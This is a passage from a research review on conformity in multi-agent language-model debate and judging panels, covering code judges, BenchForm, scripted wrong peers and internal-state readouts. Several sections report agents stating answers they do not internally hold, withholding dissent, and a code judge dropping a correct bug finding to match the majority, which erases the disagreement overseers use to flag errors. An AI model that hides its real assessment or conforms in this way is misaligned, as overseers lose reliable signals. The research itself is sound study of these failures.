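The first version of the paper concluded that text which merely looks like reasoning is persuasive. That holds for GPT-4o, but empty reasoning made DeepSeek-V4-Flash more sceptical and hardly affected Qwen3-Plus. A specific wrong argument misled all three models more than an empty one. Hao and colleagues warn that the texts differ in length, so the effect may not come from the content alone. The test also used prepared text, and agents' own mistakes may be more or less persuasive.

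An agent that changes its answer in a debate usually writes out a justification, but in many cases it has already settled on the peer's answer before writing it. Batra and colleagues tested this by interrupting agents after they had read the latest messages, but before they had written any reasoning, and forcing them to choose an option. Among Qwen3.5-9B agents that went on to change their answer in a debate, the forced choice already matched the new answer 65.4% of the time, compared with 22.3% in the no-peer control. The gap was similar for Gemma-4-E4B (48.5% against 12.6%) and smaller for Llama-3.1-8B (52.4% against 35.4%).

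### Whether confidence predicts a harmful flip

If only unsure agents gave up right answers, a debate could protect the confident agents' answers and let the others change theirs. Hao and colleagues recorded stated confidence (from 0 to 100) and token-probability confidence with each blind answer. The model writes its option letter after its reasoning, so a high token probability may only mean that the letter follows from that reasoning.

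| Blind answers | Number | Mean stated confidence | Mean token-probability confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 18,406 | 99.5% | 91.7% |
| Wrong | 6,094 | 97.2% | 87.1% |

The agents were right 75.1% of the time and stated nearly 99% confidence on average. Wrong answers got lower scores, but the difference is small compared with the spread within each group, which is 16 to 20 points for token-probability confidence. A vote weighted by the stated scores would almost always give the same answer as a majority vote, because one agent at 99% cannot outweigh two at 97%.

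Hao and colleagues then tried to predict which of the 1,466 agents with a steady right answer would give it up. They measured success by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen harmful adoption gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen case without one. Random guessing scores 0.5. Four features of the peers' answers, including how many peers agreed with the agent and the size of the largest wrong group, reached 0.789. Three confidence measures based on token probabilities, together with the length of the agent's reasoning, reached 0.479, no better than chance. All eight features together reached 0.784, so adding confidence and reasoning length did not improve the prediction.

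Confidence did matter in another of their tests. They took 14,055 cases that both GPT-4o and Qwen3-Plus had answered correctly, and showed each model the same four anonymous peers, three giving the same wrong answer and one giving the right answer. GPT-4o changed its answer in 5.05% of cases and Qwen3-Plus in 2.91%. Confidence was lower in the answers the models changed than in those they kept, by 1.33 standard deviations for GPT-4o and 1.83 for Qwen3-Plus.

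The two results are compatible. The second test held the peers constant, so their number could not explain who gave in. It was also not limited to disputed questions, so it included many answers that the models were almost certain of, and confidence distinguishes these from the uncertain ones. When copies of the model have already disagreed on a question, most answers are uncertain, so confidence distinguishes less between them.

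### A prompt against following the majority

Hao and colleagues also tried to prevent harmful adoption by prompting the agent to re-evaluate the question first and to change its original answer only if it could identify a concrete reason why that answer was wrong, not merely because others had chosen differently.

They first tried the prompt on agents they knew to be right, choosing the 294 at highest predicted risk from the 1,466 with steady right answers. The prompt cut harmful adoption in this group from 52.7% to 39.1% and raised accuracy from 42.5% to 57.1%. But every agent in the group started with the right answer, so any instruction that made agents less likely to change their answers would have raised accuracy.

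In actual use nobody knows which agents are right, so Hao and colleagues predicted which agents would adopt any peer's answer and gave the prompt to the fifth at highest risk. Only 19.4% of these agents had started with the right answer. In the first version's figures, the prompt reduced adoption in this group by 9.0 points, of which 2.1 were beneficial adoptions. Accuracy did not improve (the estimated change was −0.8 points). The other 6.9 points are listed as negative adoptions, but they must include moves from one wrong answer to another, since the two categories add up to the total. Preventing those moves does not affect accuracy, which helps explain why accuracy did not improve even though the prompt blocked about three times as many negative adoptions as beneficial ones.

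Features that can be computed in actual use predicted adoption quite well (AUC 0.804) but were much worse at predicting changes from right to wrong answers (0.661). Qu and colleagues saw a similar problem when they asked models to reflect before finalising their answers, as the models became less likely to change them at all.

*One Axis, No Brake* (2026) gives a general reason for these failures. A revision can only be harmful if the first answer was right, so blocking only harmful revisions requires distinguishing right first answers from wrong ones. A filter's performance is therefore limited by how well the available signals, including the model's confidence, separate the two. Across six model families, that separation had an AUC of between 0.64 and 0.89. Directly changing a model's internal representation of correctness made it revise more or less often, but harmful and beneficial revisions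 rose and fell together. Giving the agents more information before they revised did help.

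## Seven code judges and the loss of disagreement

When agents disagree about a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. Whoever runs the group can treat the disagreement as a warning and send the question to a person, a stronger model or a test. This works even if nobody knows which agent is right, but only if the agents still disagree when someone looks at the vote.

In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) tracked the votes of seven models from seven providers, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, as they judged 600 programs. Tests determined which programs were correct. Each judge first labeled a program correct or incorrect without seeing the other verdicts. It then saw the other six verdicts, with the first 400 characters of each explanation, and judged the program again. The judges did this for three rounds.

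### One round of debate

In some responses a script could not find a verdict, so Shu tracked a fixed cohort of 291 programs with usable verdicts throughout.

| Round | Unanimous votes | Votes of 4 to 3 | Verdicts changed since the previous round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (blind) | 39.5% | 10 | n/a |
| 1 | 95.2% | 2 | 11.78% |
| 2 | 98.6% | 0 | 0.74% |
| 3 | 99.3% | 0 | 0.10% |

The first exchange produced 93% of the rise in unanimity. The majority was right on 91.8% of the programs before debate and 92.4% after. Debate corrected two wrong majorities and overturned no correct ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

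Across the 323 programs with usable verdicts in both of the first two rounds, Shu counted 276 verdicts that judges changed in round 1. In six of these cases, the judge's peers had tied. Of the other 270 changes, 96.3% went towards the verdict that most of the judge's peers had given.

That figure is weaker evidence of conformity than it seems. With only two possible verdicts, whether a judge that changes its verdict moves towards the majority depends only on which side it started on. The 96.3% therefore means that dissenters changed their verdicts far more often than judges in the majority did. The majority was usually right, so many dissenters may have changed because they caught their own mistakes on a second reading.

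### When one ballot decides the vote

Model judges often miss bugs when they read code. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) reports that 37% of the cases where judges passed faulty code came from wrong behaviour they had not noticed, such as a missing check for null values. Running the program can expose such a bug, so Shu tested the effect of replacing one judge's vote with an execution check.

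Replacing one of the seven judges with the check reverses the verdict only if the vote is 4 to 3, the replaced judge is in the majority, and the check contradicts that majority. A 5-to-2 vote would narrow to 4 to 3 at worst. Adding the check as an eighth ballot could turn a 4-to-3 vote into a tie but could not reverse it. Before debate, the check could therefore affect at most 10 of the 291 programs.

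Shu replaced each judge in turn with the check on every program, for 2,037 substitutions per round. In the blind round, eight substitutions changed the group's verdict, all from wrong to right. These came from two programs, where replacing any of the four majority judges corrected the verdict. Averaged over the seven judges, the check raised accuracy by 0.39 percentage points, with a lower confidence bound of zero. It changed no verdicts in later rounds. By round 2 no 4-to-3 votes remained, so replacing one judge with even a perfect check could not have changed a verdict.

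Debate may already have made the corrections the check would have made. The judges initially split 4 to 3 on twelve of the 323 programs. One round of debate corrected the majority on two of them and made no correct majority wrong.

A check that can overrule even a unanimous panel needs some way to choose which verdicts to overrule. Shu tried a rule that overruled only 4-to-3 votes. On the blind votes it raised accuracy by 0.69 points and made no mistakes, but it corrected only two verdicts, and it never applied after debate. A rule that could overrule any vote was right only a third of the time after debate, and accuracy fell by 0.34 points, a net loss of just one program. In *Minority Sentinel*, He (2026) trained a classifier on debate logs to choose which majorities to overturn.

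### A second look without peers

Shu reran round 1 from the same blind verdicts under different conditions to find out why the judges converged. The table covers the 280 programs with usable responses in every condition.

| What the judges saw | Unanimous votes |
|---|---|
| Blind round | 43.2% |
| Random verdicts with stock explanations | 78.2% |
| No peers, only a request for a careful second look | 83.6% |
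| Peers' real verdicts without reasoning | 89.6% |
| Full debate | 93.9% |

The no-peer control, like the one Hao and colleagues used for individual agents, reproduced 79.6% of the increase in unanimity. Verdicts without explanations reproduced 91.5%. Adding the explanations raised unanimity by another 4.3 points (95% interval 0.7 to 8.1). The judges saw only the start of each explanation, so full explanations might have had more effect.

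Most of the agreement therefore formed without contact between the judges, though they may still share blind spots. As in Hao and colleagues' experiment, asking the judges to look again may itself have caused some of the changes.

In the random condition, each fake verdict was "correct" with probability 0.82, the rate at which the real judges had passed programs in the blind round. Although the fake verdicts were unrelated to the program, 89.5% of the changes were towards the random majority's verdict. Shu takes this as evidence that the labels influence the judges.

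But when six labels are each "correct" with probability 0.82, the majority is "correct" about 92% of the time, tied about 6% and "incorrect" about 1%. Moving towards the displayed majority therefore almost always meant moving from "incorrect" to "correct", and judges that simply became more lenient on a second reading would have produced a similar figure. Random labels led to less unanimity than no labels, which is better evidence of steering. This may be because they kept some judges from rejecting faulty programs. Labels that were "incorrect" half the time would have tested for steering more directly.

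The judges also differed in how often they changed their verdicts after seeing real peers, from 0.7% for GLM-5-Turbo to 26.1% for Doubao-Seed-1.6. They ranked in almost the same order with random peers. These differences could reflect how easily each model conforms, but also how often its verdict changes when it judges the same program twice.

In other debates, peers increased agreement much more. In a twelve-round experiment with three copies of one small model, Batra and colleagues found that 94 to 99% of the groups that disagreed at first were unanimous by the end, compared with about 36% when the agents reconsidered alone. In Shu's panel, divided votes fell from 159 to 46 after the second look without peers and to 17 after full debate. Batra and colleagues' questions mostly offered more than two answers, which leaves more ways to disagree, but the models and prompts differed too, so it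 isn't clear what caused the larger effect.

Not every debate ends in agreement. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), committee members switched options in only 4.1 to 5.2% of turns, and kept their first option throughout the debate in more than 92% of comparisons. Even a low rate of change can remove a lot of disagreement in a large panel, because a single dissenter is enough to split the vote. Shu's judges changed fewer than 12% of their verdicts in round 1, yet unanimity rose by 56 points.

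### How much the disagreement was worth

In the blind round, the majority was wrong on 24 of the 291 programs, and at least one judge dissented on 16 of them. By round 3 the majority was wrong on 22, and all 22 votes were unanimous. Dissent would have flagged two thirds of the errors before the debate and none after it. In one case, a judge that had spotted a bug gave up its verdict because "the majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation".

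Dissent was a poor guide to errors even before debate, though, because it was so common. About 176 of the blind votes were split, and the majority was right on 160 of them. Its error rate was 9.1% on split votes and 7.0% on unanimous ones. Checking every split vote would have meant reviewing 60% of the programs to find 67% of the errors, which is little better than picking programs at random. Close votes were probably more informative, since at least two of the ten 4-to-3 majorities were wrong. The size of the minority therefore seems to be a better warning than its presence, and debate removed both warnings.

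Blind unanimity is not very reliable either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. When all nine agreed, they matched the majority of 100 human annotators 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Kohli estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth by dividing the number of judges, *k*, by 1 + (*k* − 1)φ, where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With a correlation of 0.391, the nine judges were worth 2.18 votes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a lower correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them worth about 3.5 votes.

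Batra and colleagues applied the same formula to their debates. After twelve rounds, their three agents were equivalent to between 1.02 and 1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 when they reconsidered alone.

Dissent can also help the agents themselves. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, modelled agents that privately hold one answer but may state another. An agent that disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer anyway with probability *c*, and then adopts it privately with probability *a*. Agents that state their own answer may reconsider when they see dissent, and γ is the net rate at which this corrects them. A small correct minority grows only if (1 − *c*)γ > *ca*, or equivalently *c* < γ/(γ + *a*). If *a* is 0.5 and γ is 0.6, the minority can grow only if agents hide their disagreement less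 than about 55% of the time.

Mansuri and colleagues estimated these rates for nine models by asking each agent for its answer both in the discussion and in a private query. The further withholding rose above the limit for a setting, the less discussion improved on a vote. Forcing agents always to withhold dissent nearly eliminated this improvement, while forcing them never to withhold it helped only one of four models, GPT-4o-mini. A similar private query might have shown whether Shu's dissenting judges had changed their assessment of the code or only the verdict they gave the panel.

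### Doubt that remains after agreement

When a debate ends in a unanimous vote, the agents' stated confidence may still give some warning that the answer is wrong. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, had Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B debate questions from MMLU-Pro and give a probability for every option. Of the 1,963 questions on which the agents disagreed at first, 469 (23.9%) ended in a unanimous wrong answer. Wang and colleagues averaged the agents' probabilities and flagged a question if more than one option remained above a cutoff fitted on questions with known answers.

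The fitted method flagged 81.9% of the unanimous wrong answers and 31.9% of the unanimous right ones. A simpler rule, which flagged a question whenever the top option's average probability was below 95%, did about as well (79.4% and 26.8%). Results varied widely by subject. In law, the fitted method flagged nearly everything, including 95.9% of the right answers, while in maths it caught only 11.4% of the wrong ones. The agents' probabilities were therefore still somewhat informative after they had agreed, but in some subjects they were of little use for deciding what to check.

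*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) proposes measuring how low a probability a second model assigns to the first model's answer. The method needs no debate or known correct answers, and it is meant to catch errors that the first model makes with high confidence.

### The programs that dropped out

Shu's cohort is easier than the full set of 600 programs. By round 1, 277 programs had lost at least one usable verdict, and Doubao-Seed-1.6 was involved in 256 of those losses. The losses were concentrated on programs that the judges disagreed about, where an outside check would matter most. Unanimity still jumped when Shu left out Doubao-Seed-1.6, and it jumped in panels of three to seven judges. But neither test recovers the verdicts missing on the hardest programs.

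Two more runs of the first debate round ended with 94.0% and 95.3% unanimity. On 141 maths problems, one round of debate raised unanimity from 73.8% to 97.2%, and the number of unanimous wrong answers rose from one to seven. Shu did not repeat all the controls on these problems.

The paper is a single-author preprint, though Shu released the stored records and analysis scripts so that others can check the figures. The jump in unanimity is based on hundreds of programs, but the result about the outside check is based on ten close votes and two corrections. Shu recommends running the check on the blind votes, before any judge takes a second look. A group that wants to debate can still do this by having a script save the blind votes before the agents see one another's answers.

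## Scripted peers who are all wrong

Shu's judges and most of Hao and colleagues' GPT-4o agents read answers that other agents had produced, so the pressure on them varied from question to question. Other researchers write the peers' answers themselves and have one model answer a question after reading several peers who all give the same wrong answer, much as Asch's confederates did. The experimenters can choose how many peers there are, what they say and how often they have been right before. But such peers usually give no arguments and never change their answers.

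### BenchForm

Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, built a benchmark called BenchForm for this kind of test. It has 3,299 multiple-choice questions from 13 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems. Some have a provable answer, such as the order of five objects described by clues. Others, such as choosing a film similar to four given ones, depend on judgement. Six peers with names like Mary and Tom each state their choice in one sentence, and the model answers last. There are five protocols:

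- Raw: the model answers alone.
- Correct Guidance: all six peers give the right answer.
- Wrong Guidance: all six peers give the same wrong answer.
- Trust: the prompt first shows five earlier questions that the peers answered correctly. On the current question they all give the same wrong answer.
- Doubt: the peers were wrong on the five earlier questions, and on the current one they are right.

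Weng and colleagues define the conformity rate as the share of a model's right answers under Raw that turn wrong under another protocol. For Correct Guidance, the rate is instead the share of wrong answers under Raw that turn right. The independence rate is the share of right answers under Raw that stay right under both Trust and Doubt. The table shows the results in percent for nine of the models, which date from 2023 and 2024.

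| Model | Right alone | Wrong answers corrected (Correct Guidance) | Right answers lost (Wrong Guidance) | Lost (Trust) | Lost (Doubt) | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 51.2 | 84.5 | 83.1 | 81.5 | 83.7 | 6.1 |
| GPT-4o | 72.3 | 53.0 | 24.4 | 37.9 | 26.6 | 55.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 52.9 | 98.5 | 95.1 | 78.7 | 27.5 | 20.3 |
| Qwen2-72B | 69.1 | 56.1 | 28.9 | 30.5 | 30.0 | 57.6 |
| Gemma2-27B | 62.4 | 67.7 | 39.7 | 28.4 | 66.1 | 28.0 |
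| Llama3-70B | 65.6 | 35.9 | 14.7 | 44.4 | 69.9 | 28.6 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 53.0 | 32.3 | 35.3 | 31.5 | 91.2 | 7.8 |
| Llama3.1-70B | 64.1 | 12.0 | 9.2 | 15.6 | 73.5 | 26.4 |
| Llama3.1-405B | 74.1 | 29.0 | 10.0 | 15.3 | 43.2 | 56.1 |

Qwen2-7B repeated whatever the peers said, right or wrong. Larger models in the same family were more independent, though they were also more accurate when answering alone. The largest models from five families lost an average of 23.5% of their right answers under Wrong Guidance, 31.3% under Trust and 47.2% under Doubt.

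Weng and colleagues treat all three figures as conformity, but the peers are right under Doubt, so a model that goes wrong there has moved away from them. The prompts also contain the model's own replies to the earlier questions. In the printed examples, these replies match the peers' under Trust and contradict them under Doubt. A model that continued the pattern would lose right answers in both protocols, even without assessing how reliable the peers were.

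A model can have a low conformity rate without judging well. Llama3.1-70B lost only 9.2% of its right answers under Wrong Guidance, but its accuracy rose from 64.1% alone to 73.7% when all six peers were wrong and fell to 45.4% when all six were right. It seems to have tended to disagree with the group whatever the group answered, and on a question with two options, disagreeing with wrong peers gives the right answer. The Raw protocol gives each model's answers without peers, but Weng and colleagues do not report how often those answers change when the model answers again, so some of the lost right answers may not be due to the peers.

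### Past rounds and dissenting peers

Weng and colleagues found a modest effect from raising the number of earlier questions from one to five. Llama3-70B's losses rose from 33.9% to 44.4% under Trust and from 62.3% to 69.9% under Doubt. GPT-4o's losses under Trust barely changed (37.7% to 37.9%).

The size of the majority mattered more. The prompt always had six peers, and in the smallest setting they split evenly between two answers. GPT-4o lost 17.3% of its right answers under Trust in that setting, compared with 37.9% when all six agreed.

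Some models lost more of their right answers when one peer dissented from the wrong majority. Llama3.1-405B lost 15.3% of its right answers under Trust when all six peers were wrong, but 29.7% when one of them gave the right answer. Qwen2-72B showed the same pattern. The dissenter had been wrong on all the earlier questions, which may have made the other five peers look more reliable.

A correct ally can also increase conformity if it belongs to another group. *LLMs Trust Their Own* told each model that it belonged to a group, such as "Group Blue", and labelled its seven peers as members of the same group or another one. Without labels, the 12 models adopted the peers' wrong answer 13.3% of the time. The rate was 16.7% when the wrong majority came from the model's own group, and 21.4% when there was also a correct ally from the other group. When the wrong peers had the arbitrary label "Group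 Green", a "Group Blue" model adopted their answer only 4.2% of the time.

### Two prompts against conformity

Weng and colleagues tried two ways of making models more independent. The first, an "empowered persona", replaces the usual instruction to be a helpful assistant with a description of the model as a thoughtful, independent thinker who checks others' answers against its own knowledge. The second, reflection, adds a message after the model has answered, asking it to re-evaluate that answer and put its own judgement first.

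| Independence rate | Default | Persona | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 28.6% | 40.0% | 68.5% |
| GPT-4o | 55.4% | 74.6% | 84.6% |
| GLM-4-Plus | 51.0% | 70.9% | 73.5% |

Reflection did not help every model. Qwen2-72B's losses under Trust rose from 30.5% to 45.0% because it often dropped its original answer on reflection and joined the majority. The reported gains may also be slightly overstated, since Weng and colleagues chose the final wording after testing three personas and two reflection prompts on BenchForm itself.

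The independence rate doesn't measure the benefit of listening to peers who are right. With the persona, Llama3.1-405B corrected only 13.2% of its wrong answers when six peers gave the right answer, down from 29.0%. BenchForm's tables mark this drop as an improvement, although the paper concedes that conforming to correct peers can be useful.

### Newer models and the cost of resistance

Hussain and Nielbo (2026) measured that tradeoff in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*. They tested 23 open models, released between 2023 and 2026, on MMLU, GPQA and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions without answer options. Resistance is how often a model keeps a right answer when its peers all give the same wrong one. Receptivity is how often it replaces a wrong answer when its peers all give the right one.

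Four wrong peers reversed 22.8% of the right answers on MMLU, 54.8% on GPQA and 71.0% on SimpleQA. On MMLU, the rate ranged from 1.8% to 83.7% across models. More accurate models gave in less, but the number of active parameters was unrelated to conformity, so the advantage of large models in BenchForm may come from their accuracy. Guessing explains some of the reversals. However, models probably knew the answers they had also kept against a single wrong peer, and four peers still reversed 14.7% of those on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA.

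The next table shows how the two BenchForm prompts changed resistance and receptivity, in percentage points. The last row shows the results for an instruction to work through the question step by step before answering.

| Prompt | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | +4.5 / −9.5 | +8.0 / −10.8 | +5.4 / −6.4 |
| Reflection | +7.9 / −15.3 | +8.3 / −16.0 | +10.0 / −8.0 |
| Reason first | +2.6 / +2.2 | +4.7 / −10.0 | +5.9 / −7.3 |

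On MMLU, reflection would help overall only if an agent with a right answer met a unanimous wrong group about twice as often as an agent with a wrong answer met a unanimous right one. Among competent peers the opposite is more likely, because a unanimous group is usually right. Hussain and Nielbo wrote their own prompt telling models to decide on the merits and favour neither side, and it led to the same kind of trade-off (+4.9 and −10.7 on MMLU).

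On the 20 MMLU subjects where a model can work out the answer, such as maths and physics, reasoning first raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. It changed neither by much on the other 37 subjects. Hussain and Nielbo chose this split after seeing the pattern across datasets, so the result needs confirmation on new questions. It fits the finding in *One Axis, No Brake* that more information helps where a general push towards firmness does not. Reasoning step by step also halved conformity in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, from 13.3% to 6.7%, but all the peers in that test were wrong, so it could not show whether receptivity fell too.

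Peers were less persuasive when they sounded certain. When the four wrong peers stated their answer with high certainty, they reversed 18.6% of the right answers on MMLU and 58.3% on SimpleQA, compared with 22.8% and 71.0% when they stated it plainly. The script expressed certainty in words, and a numerical confidence score may have a different effect.

The most recent commercial models also follow scripted peers, within limits. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested two models each from the GPT-6, Claude 5.5 and Gemini families on ten sentences with a missing word, such as "the ___ destruction of the rainforest proceeded as scheduled". Each model first filled each blank 100 times. It then chose between two candidate words, with two fillers as extra options. It made this choice alone, and also after reading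 that up to ten other participants had all picked the word it chose less often when alone.

When ten participants all picked another word that the model often used itself, the model chose that word 49 points more often than it did alone. For words the model had never used, the shift was 30 points if the meaning was close to that of its favourite word and zero if it was far. Five participants were enough to produce most of the effect, and increasing the number to ten added less than 3 points. With ten participants and words the model already used, the shift ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

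Several words can fit such a blank, so a model that switches to a near-synonym has not made a mistake. The models almost never adopted the word far in meaning, which is the closest equivalent of Asch's plainly wrong line. That is only partly reassuring for debates, where the wrong answers come from other models and are likely to be plausible.

### The same answer without a speaker

In scripted experiments meant to show that models respond to peers, the models may be responding to the text itself. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, tested this with six open models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. After a model answered a question, the script inserted six lines that all asserted the same wrong answer, then asked the question again. The lines named different kinds of speaker or none.

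| What the model saw before answering again | Right answers that turned wrong |
|---|---|
| Only a request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six lines asserting an option that does not exist | 15.2% |
| Six lines from "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on | 57.4% |
| Six lines with no speaker | 66.5% |
| Six lines from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

Naming ordinary people as the source made the wrong answer slightly less persuasive than giving no source. If conformity means switching to an answer because peers hold it, much of what such experiments count may not be conformity. However, a statement with no source isn't quite neutral, because a model may treat it as coming from the user or as an established fact. Hu and Qu also used only small models, and the frontier models tended not to adopt implausible words, which suggests that newer models do not follow every repeated claim.

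### A country that nobody names

An agent that gives in to its peers may have changed its mind, which social psychologists call private acceptance, or it may only be going along outwardly, which they call public compliance. If agents only comply, a unanimous vote overstates how much they agree.

Models' own explanations are not a reliable guide to why they conform. Weng and colleagues asked two models to explain 514 of the answers they had counted as conformity. Llama3-70B acknowledged that its peers had influenced it in 160 of 254 cases, and Qwen2-72B did so in 7 of 260. Both had changed their answers in the same experiment, so the gap probably reflects how each model describes itself more than why it changed.

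In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) first tried to read an agent's preferred answer to multiple-choice questions from its internal state. To check the method, they had a coordinator tell the agent which letter to report, whatever its own answer was. The method never ranked the agent's own letter first in 1,000 such cases, so it could not detect a known disagreement.

They then turned from the answer to an intermediate step. To complete the statement "The capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located is ...", a model has to get from the church to Spain, which Ni and Zou call the bridge, and then from Spain to Madrid. The agent first completes the statement alone and writes Madrid. Three scripted peers then say Rome, which would be right if the church were in Italy, and a moderator asks the agent to complete the statement again. Neither Spain nor Italy appears in the transcript.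 If the agent now writes Rome while its internal state still represents Spain, it has computed the step that leads to Madrid but given a different answer.

Ni and Zou took most of their statements from a set of 45,595 facts with this two-step structure. They used only those that a model could complete correctly, both as a whole and one step at a time. Depending on the model, that left 3 to 9% of the set.

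### Reading the internal state

A language model processes text in a series of layers, between 32 and 64 in these models. It keeps a long list of numbers for each token, and each layer adjusts these lists. After the last layer, a fixed calculation turns the latest token's list into a score for every token that could come next.

To see what a middle layer contains, researchers can apply that final calculation early and check which words score highest, a method called the logit lens. It can miss a word because middle layers may store information in a different form from the last layer. The Jacobian lens first translates the middle layer's list into the form used at the end, using measurements of how small changes at that layer affect the last one, averaged over ordinary text. The highest-scoring words are those the model is ready to say, even if it says something else.

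Ni and Zou applied both lenses just before the agent began its second answer. They counted a hit if a token from the bridge's name ranked in the top 100 of at least 128,000 tokens. The score was the bridge's hit rate minus the hit rate for an unrelated country or city that also appeared nowhere in the transcript. For example, hit rates of 90% for Spain and 5% for the unrelated country would give a score of 0.85. They chose the layers for each model using separate questions and registered the choice before the main test.

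### Agents that gave in

| Model | Gave in to three peers | Bridge score among those that gave in | Gave in with earlier answer hidden | Bridge score with earlier answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

The first two columns of figures come from the main test. In three of the four models, agents that gave in still represented their original premise clearly more often than an unrelated one. In Llama, the difference was statistically detectable but negligible. Logit lens scores in the same layers were low, between 0.00 and 0.06.

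The high score for Qwen3.5-4B comes from only 54 agents, which gave in on questions where the bridge was unusually easy to read from the start. When Ni and Zou compared the same questions with and without peer pressure, giving in lowered the score in every model. The score kept 89% of its value in Qwen3.5-4B, 52% in Qwen3.6-27B, 28% in Gemma and 6% in Llama.

The scores also depend on the cutoff. If a hit requires a place in the top 10, only Qwen3.5-4B scores above zero (0.12). With a cutoff of 500, the four scores are 0.70, 0.41, 0.56 and 0.21.

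Although the Sagrada Familia is the clearest example, no agent in three of the models gave in on a capital-city question. The results for those models come from questions about people's birthplaces and universities, such as which country a person's birth city is in.

Except in Gemma, peers persuaded far fewer agents when they correctly placed the church in Spain but gave the wrong capital than when they wrongly placed it in Italy and gave Rome as Italy's capital. When the peers got the country wrong, agents gave in about as often as in the main test, or more often (8%, 49%, 52% and 97%, in the table's order). When they got only the capital wrong, the rates were 0%, 6%, 24% and 8%.

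### Hiding the agent's earlier answer

An agent's first answer stays in the transcript, so the agent might recover Spain from its earlier answer, Madrid. To test this, Ni and Zou replaced the earlier answer with "(answer submitted)". In all four models, agents that gave in still represented the bridge (last column of the table). They also did so when they had not answered before, so they can compute the premise from the question alone.

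Hiding agents' earlier answers had a much larger effect on how often they gave in. Qwen3.5-4B gave in on 89% of the questions when its earlier answer was hidden, compared with 8% when it was visible. Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma also gave in more often. Llama gave in less often, 71% of the time instead of 90%, and its bridge score rose from almost zero to 0.25.

Ni and Zou do not explain why the models differed. Three of them were prompted to continue a plain transcript. An agent that sees its own earlier line may repeat it, and one that sees only the answer "Rome" three times may repeat that, in keeping with Hu and Qu's results. Llama's prompt used a chat format that presented the peers' statements as a user's message. If Llama's own answer came just before, that message may have looked like a correction from the user, which chat models often accept.

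Conformity rates are hard to compare between experiments that show agents their own earlier answers and experiments that don't. Hao and colleagues showed each agent its previous answer. BenchForm's Wrong Guidance prompt does not, so the model sees its peers' answers before giving its own in that conversation. Qwen3.5-4B conformed on 62% of questions when it first answered after its peers. Debate designers could easily keep in view the answer each agent gave before seeing its peers' answers, but it is worth checking the effect on the model in use, because doing so made Llama conform more.

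### What the readout does not establish

An agent can represent a premise without believing it. It may represent Spain because the question mentions the Sagrada Familia, even if it now treats Rome as the better answer. Agents that gave in also represented the premise behind their peers' answer (0.40 in Qwen3.5-4B), though for most questions this may be only because the premise is associated with the answer they were about to write.

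The readout can also miss a premise. In a separate test, a coordinator told every agent which wrong answer to give, regardless of what it believed. The agents complied almost every time, and their bridge scores fell from between 0.48 and 0.79 when they answered alone to 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B and between 0.00 and 0.04 in the other models. This is the only case in which the agents were certainly just complying, and their premises mostly disappeared from the readout. A score near zero, like Llama's in the main test, therefore does not show that an agent was persuaded.

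Ni and Zou also tested whether the premise could still affect the answer. In agents that had given in, they strengthened the bridge by adding the pattern that the Jacobian lens associates with it to the agents' internal state. In Qwen3.5-4B, this made the original answer the most likely next word in 41% of cases, compared with 8% when they added an unrelated bridge. In Qwen3.6-27B, the figures were 19% and 9%, and their margins of error touch. It had no effect in Gemma or Llama. Adding the pattern for the original answer brought that answer back 66 to 98% of the time in all four models, so the technique works, but in Gemma and Llama the premise may play no part in the answer or may act in a way this method doesn't affect. Ni and Zou chose the strength of the intervention after seeing the results, so even the Qwen figures are provisional.

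Finally, Ni and Zou let three copies of each model debate without a script. Few agents gave up a right answer for a peer's wrong one on facts the model knew. Only Llama had enough of these agents to analyse, 29 in total, with a bridge score of 0.20. Ni and Zou also treated the candidate answer that ranked highest in each agent's internal state as its internal vote, and compared the winner of these votes with the winner of the stated votes. After the first exchange, the stated votes were at least as accurate as the internal ones in every model.

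| Model | Accuracy of stated votes | Accuracy of internal votes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 76% | 71% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 78% | 70% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 81% | 79% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71% | 69% |

Internal votes were more accurate than stated votes only in the later rounds with Qwen3.6-27B, where stated votes fell to 30% accuracy and then rose to 44%, while internal votes stayed between 66% and 69%. Of the 648 agents that were right after the first exchange, only two adopted a peer's answer, so conformity did not cause the fall. Another 414 switched to an answer that no peer had given, and Ni and Zou could not explain why.

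## One persuasive or overconfident agent

A single agent can also change a group's answer without majority support. It may argue more convincingly than the others, or it may report higher confidence when the scheme gives more weight to confident agents. Most experiments on this replace the open debate with opposing speakers and a separate model that reads their arguments and chooses an answer.

### A calm truth and a confident falsehood

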